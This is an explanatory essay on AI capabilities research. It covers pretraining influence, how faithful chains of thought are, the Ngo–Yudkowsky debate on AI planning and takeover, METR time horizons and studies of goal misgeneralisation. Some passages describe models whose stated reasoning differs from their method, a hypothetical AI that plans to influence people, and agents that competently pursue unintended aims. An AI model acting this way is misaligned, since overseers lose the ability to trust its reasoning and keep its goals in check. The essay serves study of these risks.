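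Measuring a document's influence directly would mean removing it, training the model again and comparing the two models, which would take far too much computation for millions of documents. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) instead used a mathematical approximation to rank 5 million documents from the pre-training data of two language models made by the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They ranked the documents for each model on 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points.

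For the smaller model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Missing answers don't fully explain the low figures for reasoning, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions the team found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500.

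The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed how to solve similar problems. With the larger model, the top 100 documents for all 20 slope questions included some that gave the method for finding the slope of a line through (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), which is (y₂ − y₁) ÷ (x₂ − x₁), as a formula or in code. Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others. This pattern was mostly absent for factual questions, and for control questions that looked like the reasoning ones but needed no reasoning.

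Ruis and colleagues examined only a sample of the training data, so they may have missed rare documents containing the answers the models used. They think this is unlikely, partly because the questions were simple and the influential documents were clearly relevant. They also did not study the effect of later training, and they chose types of question that the models answered correctly at least 80% of the time.

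Their findings are compatible with the model using a bag of heuristics. To solve (7 − 4) × 7, for example, a model can learn from documents to do the brackets first and write down each result, but use heuristics to get 3 and 21. A model may also apply the slope formula without knowing why it works, as may a student who has memorised it. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) gives some further support for the idea that methods can be learned separately from facts. In its experiments, training language models on abstract, rule-based data before ordinary text, code or mathematics improved their later learning.

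### Written steps as evidence

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the method it used, so reading the explanation, though easiest, is not enough to identify the method. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced its activity on this version of the question too and found the same two paths as before, with no carrying. They attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, and to add by a different process.

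Several experiments reported by Quanta Magazine cast doubt on how reliably a chain of thought shows a model's method, even though the model writes it before answering and can use what it has written. In 2025, Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. A model trained only on correct steps still sometimes wrote invalid ones before a correct answer. In 2024, researchers at New York University showed that rows of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought.

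The dots may help because a network does a limited amount of calculation for each piece of text, so extra pieces let it calculate more, even if they mean nothing. This shows that useful work can happen without appearing in the text, but not that readable steps are normally as empty as dots.

Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that between 30% and 60% of the steps written by open reasoning models had minimal causal effect on the models' answers to mathematics questions. The models did almost as well with half their steps removed. But a step can have little effect because other steps repeat or check it, just as switching off one heuristic left much of Llama's arithmetic intact.

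Kambhampati explains these findings with a hypothesis he calls "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern-matching and reasoning but closer to pattern-matching. On this view, a reasoning model pieces together a likely solution from the kinds of worked steps it has learned to imitate. The steps it writes help the way mumbling can help a person remember something, so they don't have to be correct or even meaningful. Code and mathematics suit this process because developers can check results automatically and reward models for correct ones.

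Bubeck says instead that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would. He cites its 2026 proof about the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in mathematics, and says the model found the proof without a separate program to check its logic. The proof was new, so the model can't have simply recalled it whole. But it could have built the proof from familiar steps, as humans often do, so the result alone doesn't rule out Kambhampati's hypothesis.

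The influence study doesn't settle the matter either. It is evidence against the model retrieving stored answers, but approximate retrieval needs only stored examples of steps. A model that retrieves a sound method and applies it correctly to any new numbers is doing what a clerk does with long multiplication. The disagreement is then about whether the model applies its methods reliably and whether its written steps contribute to that.

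Testers could check whether a model relies on its written steps by changing one and letting the model continue. Suppose it has written an intermediate total of 1,540 and still has to double it. If testers change the total to 1,560, a model that relies on the step should answer 3,120 instead of 3,080. If the text only helps it recall an answer, the answer should stay the same or change unpredictably. The total should be hard to recalculate, because a careful reasoner might otherwise notice the change and correct it.

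A developer could also train a model without any worked examples of a particular rule, then ask it a question that explains the rule and requires applying it. If each step is easy, a model that reasons as people do should usually answer correctly, while one that depends on examples of similar steps should struggle. If a model passed this test with many different rules, its success would be hard to explain by approximate retrieval.

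Outside researchers can try both tests on open models, but those may not behave like the strongest ones. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. Only OpenAI could have changed an original step to see whether the model still produced the proof.

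## How much a high-stakes task requires working out

Researchers can't yet tell whether the strongest models recall their mathematics or reason it out. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought that, for the most dangerous tasks, researchers could tell without looking inside the model. He argued that some tasks are so unlike anything people have done that recall can't be enough, so an AI that succeeds at one must be able to plan in a general way.

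He made this argument in pieces, in reply to questions, when Ngo and Yudkowsky talked on 5 and 8 September. He later asked readers not to call any of it his main argument, because he had fitted his answers to Ngo and would have stressed other points with someone else. Put in order, the answers come to four steps:

1. Some tasks that could change the whole world, such as designing a new technology, have no worked examples to recall.
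2. A system that does such a task must therefore model the world and search for actions that lead to the wanted result.
3. Training that produces this ability for one task also produces most of what other tasks need.
4. An AI that is good enough at the task will therefore be close to being able to take over the world.

His usual example was nanotechnology, here meaning tiny machines that copy themselves and work in the open air. He thought the first people to build a very powerful AI would need to use it for something on that scale, to stop others from building one that destroys the world. The conclusion concerns only what the AI could do, since what it would actually do depends on its aims, which training may not have set as intended.

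### Tasks with no examples to recall

In a later conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky what mental steps it would take to invent nanotechnology. His answer included discarding generalisations that had governed earlier answers, finding new ways to represent a question, and deciding which questions to ask. An AI would have to do this in fields where it could get little practice, because simulating a billion training examples would take too much computation.

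Ngo wondered whether engineering needs so much depth. A car has thousands of parts that each do a specific thing, and he thought people could build early engines without relying much on deep principles. Yudkowsky answered that steam engines didn't work until engineers had the mathematics of heat. Ngo didn't dispute this, though he could have. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine to pump water out of a mine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines. Newcomen's engines wasted most of their fuel, and later engineers improved them by measuring heat, but the original technology came largely from tinkering.

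Yudkowsky also said that AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, lacked the concepts that nanotechnology would need and any machinery for inventing them. Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but expected people to get more and more out of narrow systems, for instance by training one to produce simulated examples for another. Yudkowsky replied that people who have too few real examples to train an AI also have too few to train a generator of examples.

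His reply holds only where people would have to learn the simulator from the same scarce data. In chess, Go and formal mathematics, people already know the rules exactly, so a program can produce as many correct examples as it has time for. Mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to nanotechnology, although both require discovering something new.

It can also be hard to tell whether an AI has found anything new. Ngo imagined a future GPT that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said it might do so by paraphrasing arguments from the internet, as a person with a very good memory could, and that this wouldn't enable it to do science. He didn't count well-reviewed papers as proof of that ability either, because he thought much published research only rearranges scientific sentences. Ngo called this position reasonable but noted that it made a test on which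 their predictions would differ harder to find.

### Shallow patterns with a deep search

Yudkowsky thought that inspecting a system's parts would not always reveal a search. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, the failure may adjust small patterns throughout its brain, which the cat then uses next time. No single pattern has to involve a search, but together they bring the cat to the mouse from many starting positions, because past failures tuned them all towards the same result.

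A cat chasing a mouse casts doubt on the claim that new situations require explicit planning. The cat has never chased this mouse around this chair, but patterns from other chases may be enough. Yudkowsky answered that people also search explicitly through imagined plans, and that this is partly why people, unlike cats, have spaceships.

He made his largest concession over the ABC conjecture, an unproved claim about sums a + b = c in which the numbers share no factors. The conjecture is, roughly, that the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c is rarely much smaller than c. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, and their product is 330, far more than 15. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, slightly less than 32.

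Yudkowsky imagined aliens offering a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-checkable proof of the conjecture. He said people might then succeed by building a shallow mind that learned a huge number of fairly shallow patterns from problems it set itself. Its wide memory and deep search might make up for never understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but his view of intelligence did not rule it out. Ngo replied that he was thinking instead of an AI that understood mathematics more deeply than people do and perhaps understood nothing else.

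A rough calculation shows how memory can substitute for understanding. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with 10 possible moves at each step. Trying every sequence would take 10^20 attempts. If remembered patterns narrow each choice to two moves, one of them right, only 2^20 sequences remain, or about a million. The patterns only have to rank the right move in the top two, and they can do that without representing why it is right.

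Subgoals help even more. If the program can split the proof into four parts of five steps and check each part separately, it needs at most 4 × 2^5 = 128 attempts. Human mathematicians work this way, and Yudkowsky cited this as a reason to think that mathematics is very much about goals. Choosing the intermediate results is the hard part, and it may take the understanding that the search was supposed to replace.

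Making the same million attempts would be impractical in most of science. A computer that checks one attempt a second would finish in 12 days, but a laboratory that needs a week for each would take about 20,000 years. Yudkowsky also argued that science is harder than proving theorems because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and search for experiments that would distinguish between them. Ngo saw this as a matter of degree, since some physics is barely different from mathematics. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI that only analysed data from a particle collider, without having built or run it, would be less dangerous than one that did active science, but he couldn't think of a way to save the world with it.

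Natural selection complicates the claim that new designs require a model of the world. It produced eyes and wings by trying an enormous number of variations, without predicting anything. Yudkowsky knew this and counted natural selection as a powerful search. He also asked people to picture a dangerous AI as a malfunctioning time machine that doesn't think at all but outputs whatever actions will lead to a certain result. Such a machine is dangerous because its actions work. So an AI needs a model of the world mainly to save time and money, because real trials are slow and it can only avoid them by predicting their results.

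### Gradual or sudden

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about AI alignment, accepted much of this argument. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, a log from November 2021, he agreed that plans with very large effects require thinking through consequences and obstacles, and that people will eventually build AI that does so. But he expected heuristics to become gradually less shallow until they amounted to that kind of planning. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change from having many heuristics to being able to plan.

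If Shah is right, there will be a long period in which AI is useful for difficult research but not yet able to take over. He suggested that such an AI could label the parts of another neural network in words, rewrite the network as readable code, or look for inputs that make it behave badly. Yudkowsky thought these were more of the same tricks researchers were already trying. He expected them to produce better evidence that an AI was dangerous, but no way to fix it.

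Ngo and Yudkowsky had argued over the same point. Yudkowsky said that complicated systems often contain thresholds, such as the one humans crossed when they developed culture, so we should expect some in the history of AI too. Ngo answered that people will do whatever AI can't yet do, which should make its effects more gradual. He thought the change in early humans was sudden because they had no other intelligent species to learn culture from.

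Small networks give some support to both sides. In the network that learned clock addition, the general procedure grew steadily long before the test score jumped. So a model's internal method might improve as gradually as Shah expected, while people who watch only its results might still see the sudden change Yudkowsky expected.

### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky compared wanting an AI with one skill but not a closely related one to wanting a system that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones. The first good driver of red cars that training finds will probably be able to drive blue ones too, because the two tasks have nearly everything in common. Someone could deliberately build a system that can't drive blue cars, and it may also be possible to train one that can but refuses to.

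Nobody disputes this about cars, but people disagree about whether designing tiny machines and outwitting people are as similar as driving a red car and driving a blue one. Yudkowsky's general reason for thinking they are was that a hard task contains many different subproblems. Training can find a separate solution for each or patterns that help with all of them, and he expected it to find the shared patterns first.

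His main example was human evolution. Natural selection favoured skills such as chipping flint handaxes and outmanoeuvring rivals, but the same genes produced people who could build nuclear power stations, which selection had never favoured. He added that no animal has evolved an instinct to dig up iron ore, smelt it with charcoal and make itself iron claws, however useful they would be. He thought some achievements were easy for a general mind but almost impossible for a collection of special instincts.

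Yudkowsky also pointed to GPT-3. The economist Robin Hanson had once disagreed with him, arguing that AI would need separate training in many fields. GPT-3 turned out to be more general than Hanson's view implied, and more general, for such a simple design, than even Yudkowsky had argued.

Ngo thought people were a misleading example. Genes can pass on very little of what parents have learned, so every child has to learn nearly everything again, and this favours a general ability to learn. A network's weights store what it learns, and developers can copy them. Yudkowsky accepted that this difference helps to explain why people generalise so well. Ngo also thought people want power mainly because evolution rewarded similar things, such as taking over the tribe, and an AI trained on mathematics has no such history. Yudkowsky said this was not the only reason, and Ngo agreed.

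Ngo then proposed measuring the danger by comparing how much extra reward an AI that designs tiny machines would get from learning to model people with how much it would get from improving at design. If modeling people added very little, training would do little to make the AI model people. Yudkowsky replied that our ancestors got no reward for nuclear power either. Ngo again answered that humans had to keep learning new goals in every generation, and they did not pursue the point further.

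The experiments described so far don't show skills spreading nearly that far. Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses its addition features for the dates of journal volumes, which is a clear but very small case of a blue car. In the larger Qwen model, extra mathematics training did not even help with the least similar mathematics problems.

Ngo had imagined an AI that might understand only mathematics, but OpenAI describes the model that solved the unit distance problem, one of the strongest mathematical systems, as general-purpose. That range comes partly from training on material from nearly every field. It therefore doesn't support Yudkowsky against Ngo, because it is not evidence that learning mathematics produced the model's other skills. To test whether it did, a developer would have to train one model with the mathematics and another without it, then compare their other skills.

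### Agents that lose track of what they are doing

Ngo's coherence objection concerned long-term memory, which is a separate skill from reasoning. He imagined an AI trained on scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might reason very well over that period but forget what it was doing after a week or a month, because its training never required long-term memory. He suggested that developers could make use of this by training AI in settings where a long attention span brings no benefit.

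Yudkowsky already had such limits on his list of precautions, though he didn't think that all of them together would make an AI safe. One of his doubts was that a limit on training might not limit the finished system. He recalled that the language model Transformer-XL trained on stretches of roughly 380 tokens and then handled about 4,000. This tenfold increase didn't surprise Ngo. He said that a hundredfold increase would surprise him a little, but that he assumed it would happen eventually. Yudkowsky said that it wouldn't surprise him. He also warned that information about earlier events can leak past such a limit through anything the AI reads. Many agents now have software that lets them keep notes, which is a deliberate way around the limit.

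METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has the best-known measurements of how long a task AI can handle. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, called its 50% time horizon. METR's figure for GPT-4, released in March 2023, was 3.5 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) describes the excitement when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, which METR reported as "at least 16 hours". The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is a factor of about 270, or eight doublings in three years.

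The later figures are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it hard to put an upper limit on its ability, and METR called any figure above 16 hours unreliable. Lee points out that the tasks are also self-contained and easy to check, unlike much of what people do at work.

In November, METR published new measurements using longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The report's full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The models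 did worse on tasks that required judgement. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Real work may be harder for AI than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that models can handle only much shorter tasks at these companies than in METR's tests. He adds that the length of task OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

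These results weaken Ngo's objection as a description of AI in general, since models now do far longer tasks than GPT-3 could finish. But he was talking about an agent that had never trained on long tasks. Developers want agents that can work for a long time, which gives them good reason to train agents on long tasks. The rise in time horizons may therefore show that training supplied the missing skill, as he would have expected. Time horizons also measure how long tasks take humans. A model may complete a 16-hour task in a fraction of that time, so its time horizon doesn't directly measure how long it can run before it loses track.

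Another METR study found something closer to the failure Ngo described. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had already made 82 improvements. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each further 1% of speed. It then looked for the budget at which a person and a model would achieve the same improvement, which ranged from nothing to $3,300 across the six models. Above that budget, people did better. The two best models gained about 1% and 1.5%. Losing track over a long project could explain these results, but so could a shortage of good ideas, because the project's maintainer said that many of the models' ideas were not very original.

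### From skill at science to power

Ngo argued that evolution adapted human brains very little to science and a great deal to competing for power. He concluded that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed that this was broadly true, but thought that people who don't know what the two skills have in common will overestimate how far an AI can advance in one without acquiring the other.

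Ngo answered that ignorance can also cause the opposite mistake, because people who don't know how various human abilities work tend to treat them as a single thing. Yudkowsky accepted this and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any mind must both see and hear. So neither man could settle the disagreement by appealing to what people don't know.

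Yudkowsky offered John von Neumann as evidence that great scientific ability tends to come with wider abilities. Von Neumann made major contributions to mathematics and physics, but he also held political opinions and helped to develop the theory of rational choice. One man is not much evidence, and many great mathematicians have shown no talent for politics. Human brains also share the same basic design, so abilities that go together in people may not go together in AI. In METR's November results, for example, the same generation of models did a week's work on checkable tasks but failed to design a useful test.

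Ngo also suggested an AI that plans only for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky thought it might be somewhat safer but would still be dangerous, because the AI would already have all the planning ability, and anyone could describe the real world to it as a hypothetical situation and carry out the plan.

When Shah asked for a concrete story, Yudkowsky described an AI trained on video games, puzzles, a vast amount of text, and simple tasks with robots and webcams. In Super Mario Brothers, it learns to plan around the creatures that affect what happens on the screen. In StarCraft, it learns to plan around opponents. From the text, it learns a lot about the people who wrote it. Eventually it combines what it has learned and works out that people are involved in some of its real-world problems, so it starts making plans to influence those people. Shah doubted this would happen as quickly as Yudkowsky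 seemed to think, but expected it to happen at some point.

The AI in this story trains on almost everything, so it doesn't have to generalize from science to manipulation through a deep similarity between the two. The story is therefore weaker support for the claim about red and blue cars, but more relevant to the companies that build general-purpose models, because they also train one system on conversation, code, games and science. Their customers want all of those skills in one product, so the companies may create the dangerous combination even if Ngo is right that the skills are separable.

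It remained unclear how much skill is enough. In comments that Bensinger, Tallinn and Yudkowsky wrote on the debate, Yudkowsky said he was confident that an AI well above von Neumann's level could improve itself into a superintelligence. He was less sure the further below that level an AI was, though he thought that one less intelligent than a person in some respects might manage it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, thought that the threshold could not be extremely sharp, because human genes had ended up right on it. A threshold whose location is so uncertain is difficult to test, because until an AI crosses it, anyone can say that the systems so far were not good enough.

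### The mathematics of 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. With four points, the corners of a square give four such pairs, and two equilateral triangles that share a side give five. With large numbers of points, the problem becomes very hard. According to Quanta Magazine, the model solved it in one go.

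On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, sorted into 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major question in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a problem about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, or about one group for every 11 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the results came from one fixed procedure, using about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result on average.

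In October, mathematicians had only begun to check OpenAI's 722 papers. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI made the first corrections on 7 October, when it withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results in the remaining 719 had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. The independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings.

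If each group has one main result and only those with a Lean version are right, about 150 would remain, which would still be an extraordinary number. But Lean can only confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement. People have to judge whether that statement matches the original question and whether someone had already proved it.

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager mistakenly announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, explained that he marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. This retrieval was useful, but experts at the company had mistaken it for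 discovery.

There is also a dispute about a result OpenAI announced in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Whether the accusation is true would affect how much of the proof counts as the model's own work.

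You can't tell from a proof how the model found it, even if the proof is correct and entirely new. In the rough calculation for a 20-step proof, a program with good enough patterns finds the proof after at most a million attempts, while a mathematician who sees the right intermediate results might need very few, and both could write down the same 20 lines. Knowing that the model ran for three hours doesn't help either, unless you also know how many approaches it tried and dropped in that time.

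The amount of computing could be useful evidence if OpenAI reported how it grows with a proof's difficulty. Each extra step doubles the work for a program that chooses between two moves at each step and can't break up the problem, but the work grows much more slowly if the program finds good intermediate results. OpenAI has published estimates of the computing it used, though someone would still need a fair way to count the steps in a proof.

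Another sign of deeper understanding would be a new concept that also solves problems it was not designed for. Mathematicians can only find one if they can understand the manuscripts. In the Information Age article, a mathematician writes that a senior colleague looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. A confusing proof may still contain a deep idea, but readers will need time to find it.

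### How the predictions have done

Ngo made one explicit forecast, that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly", though he added that it would take new techniques. AI has since become very good at mathematics, as he predicted, but nobody has shown whether it does mathematics shallowly. Yudkowsky also thought that mathematics was shallower than science, so this success does not count against him. He said he would be astonished if keeping up with the frontier of mathematics proved harder than developing nanotechnology, and so far mathematics has come first.

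Yudkowsky was fairly sure that GPT-4 would not write sound science papers, and he largely expected the same of GPT-5. The Erdős episode suggests that he was about right. He also considered what people might achieve five years later, which is now, by using shallow systems in any way they could. He couldn't rule out a successful scientist that thinks "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute instead of 1 deep thought per hour", but he thought such a system would more likely have learned shallow things that added up to something deep. That answer fits so many outcomes that the manuscripts can hardly count as evidence against it.

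Yudkowsky did better in predicting how the systems would change. Ngo had pointed out that it was difficult to make a trained network spend more computing on a question. Yudkowsky replied that this was a reason to expect someone to invent a kind of AI that could do so, plausibly before general intelligence arrived. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, do this by writing a longer chain of thought. He had also suspected that adding more layers to GPT-3's design would not be enough for true AGI. Developers have changed how they train models as well as the models' size, so nobody has tested that claim on its own.

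Ngo expected people to use such systems first to create wealth and make useful scientific advances. If checking confirms a good share of the manuscripts, he was right about the scientific advances, which came before any AI could take over the world.

Yudkowsky made a riskier claim when Ngo asked whether training could make an AI better at research than a person of low intelligence without giving it much general intelligence. He suspected that it could not, which Ngo called a strong prediction. Models that solve open problems in mathematics are far beyond that level. If they do it with shallow patterns, Yudkowsky underestimated what such patterns can do, and an AI might be able to do other high-stakes work the same way. If they do it with general understanding, companies have been running systems with that understanding for months without a catastrophe, so the level at which it becomes catastrophic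 must be higher. A company deciding whether to run its next model would need to know how much higher, and neither Yudkowsky nor Ngo proposed a way to measure it.

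## How two agents with the same score can carry different risks

Even a very capable model causes a catastrophe only if its abilities end up directed at something harmful. In a new situation, an agent can keep or lose its competence, and it can keep or lose the aim its developers intended. The table shows the four combinations for a delivery agent that completed all of its 1,000 known trips and now has to take a gift across a town where the main street has just closed.

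| | Aims for the recipient's house | Aims for the paying customer's house |
|---|---|---|
| Can still find a route | Delivers the gift | Drives round the closure to the wrong house |
| Can no longer find a route | Gets stuck at the barrier | Gets stuck at the barrier |

An agent that drives competently to the wrong house shows goal misgeneralisation. The two agents look the same at the barrier, so an operator who finds one there can't tell where it was heading. If the operator then improves the agent's map, a wrong aim that made no difference before will start to affect where it ends up.

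*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) argues that an agent that loses its competence risks only accidents, whereas one that competently pursues a wrong aim can use its abilities to cause arbitrarily bad outcomes. Accidents may still be serious when the agent controls a lorry or a chemical plant. But an agent that has broken down doesn't look for ways around the people trying to stop it, so the damage usually ends when someone switches it off.

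An agent that works by recall can also do great harm in familiar situations. Many computers remain unpatched against flaws published years ago, and a model that has memorized the published attacks could help a criminal use them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a milder case involving InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. When someone asked it how to steal from a grocery store, it suggested choosing a badly watched shelf, switching bar codes and bribing an employee. It did not need to work any of this out. OpenAI had told the people who rated the model's answers to put helpfulness before harmlessness, so training may have rewarded such replies. Later models usually refuse these requests, but their refusals have to withstand attempts to get round them.

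### What competence does to the risk

For harm that an agent does by pursuing a wrong aim in a new situation, the risk is a product of three chances:

risk = chance of a new situation × chance of competence there × chance of a harmful aim there

Suppose an agent has a 0.1 chance each year of meeting a kind of situation that its test didn't include, and a 0.2 chance of having a harmful aim in that situation. An agent that relies on recall might have only a 0.01 chance of staying competent there, which gives a risk of 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0002. A general agent might have a 0.8 chance, which gives 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.016, or 80 times as much. Both could still have the same test score. The general agent is as safe as the other only if its chance of a harmful aim is 80 times lower, at 0.0025.

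These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out accidents, which count in the general agent's favour. Suppose every breakdown does one unit of damage and every competent pursuit of a harmful aim does S units. The expected damage is then 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.0002 × S for the recalling agent and 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.016 × S for the general agent. The two are equal when S is 5, so the general agent is safer if competent harm is less than five times as bad as a breakdown. That may well be true for an agent that handles parcels, but it is hard to believe for one with access to a bank or a power grid.

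Companies also run many copies of the same model, which have the same weights and so probably share a harmful aim if one of them has it. If 50 copies each meet new situations independently, the chance that at least one does harm is 0.2 × (1 − 0.92^50), or about 20%, for the general agent and 0.2 × (1 − 0.999^50), or about 1%, for the recalling agent. The general agent's risk is then almost as high as the chance that the shared aim is harmful, so making the copies slightly less competent would barely reduce it.

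### Coins, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues set out to produce competent agents with the wrong aim. Their main experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which every level has a different layout. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so running right earned the same reward as going for the coin. When the team put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the enemies and obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

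A success rate alone may not show whether an agent has learned to seek the coin or just to run right. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the standard way on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent that runs right will touch many coins by accident because they lie in its path, and the extra 3.63 points may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The same researchers also trained an agent that kept learning on the new levels without any rewards. It turned back for the coin in a level where the standard agent got stuck.

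Langosco and colleagues also found that agents went for the coin much more reliably when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. Running right no longer earned the reward in those levels, so training favored agents that looked for the coin. But a developer can make this change only if they know that the coin's position needs to vary.

Sometimes the training doesn't make clear which goal the developers intended. The team trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had not favoured colour over shape, so calling this a mistake requires knowing which one the developers intended it to follow.

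In a third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward. Langosco and colleagues expect stand-in aims like this one to be common because they are often simpler than the real aim or come up more often during training.

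They also name two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, a stand-in goal must earn nearly the same reward as the real one in training but not afterwards. Second, the training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work when conditions change. Without that variety, the agent tends to memorise sequences of moves that fail on new levels. So the variety that helps an agent generalise instead of relying on recall also makes it possible for the agent to pursue the wrong goal competently.

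### How behaviour can reveal an aim

Langosco and colleagues define "aim" mathematically, without reference to what an agent feels or wants. They compare how likely the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some reward with how likely it would be if the agent were a "device" that follows a fixed policy without optimising anything. Each likelihood is an average over many possible rewards or devices, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand. The agent shows goal misgeneralisation if, in a new situation, it earns little of the intended reward but its paths are on average more likely under the assumption that it is pursuing some reward.

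As a simplified example, suppose a delivery agent drives through ten junctions with three exits each and reaches the wrong house by the shortest route. If it chose exits at random, the chance of taking that exact path would be 1 in 3^10, or 1 in 59,049. If it were taking the shortest route to one of the town's 500 addresses, each equally likely beforehand, the chance would be 1 in 500. The path is therefore about 118 times more likely if the agent has a destination than if it chooses exits at random. An observer can infer this without examining the agent's internals, but only after it has driven to the wrong house.

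Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. They count an agent's behaviour as consistent with a goal if it amounts to doing some task well, whether or not anything inside the agent represents that goal. They also require that the agent could have done the intended task in the new situation. They consider an agent capable of a task if a little extra training or a better prompt would make it perform well, though they call this definition provisional.

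### The agent that followed its partner

In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, the same agent fails in both ways. It moves around a three-dimensional world and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from game to game. It gains points for visiting the correct next sphere and loses points for visiting a wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

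When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this game. The researchers then restored the agent's view and gave it a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner skilfully around the obstacles and kept losing points until its score was far below a random agent's. It could see its score the whole time, so it had the information it needed to correct itself, but its training had never rewarded it for abandoning a partner.

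In another of their games, the agent collected apples for points and could pick up shields against monsters. One agent trained only on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters, which put it in a situation it had rarely met in training, and it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step games had met periods without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games.

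A third agent earned points by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. At first it was so bad at chopping that getting better always earned it more points. Then it became good enough to clear almost every tree in most of its worlds, and it took a long time to learn restraint. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent still cut them all down, and later learning could not bring them back.

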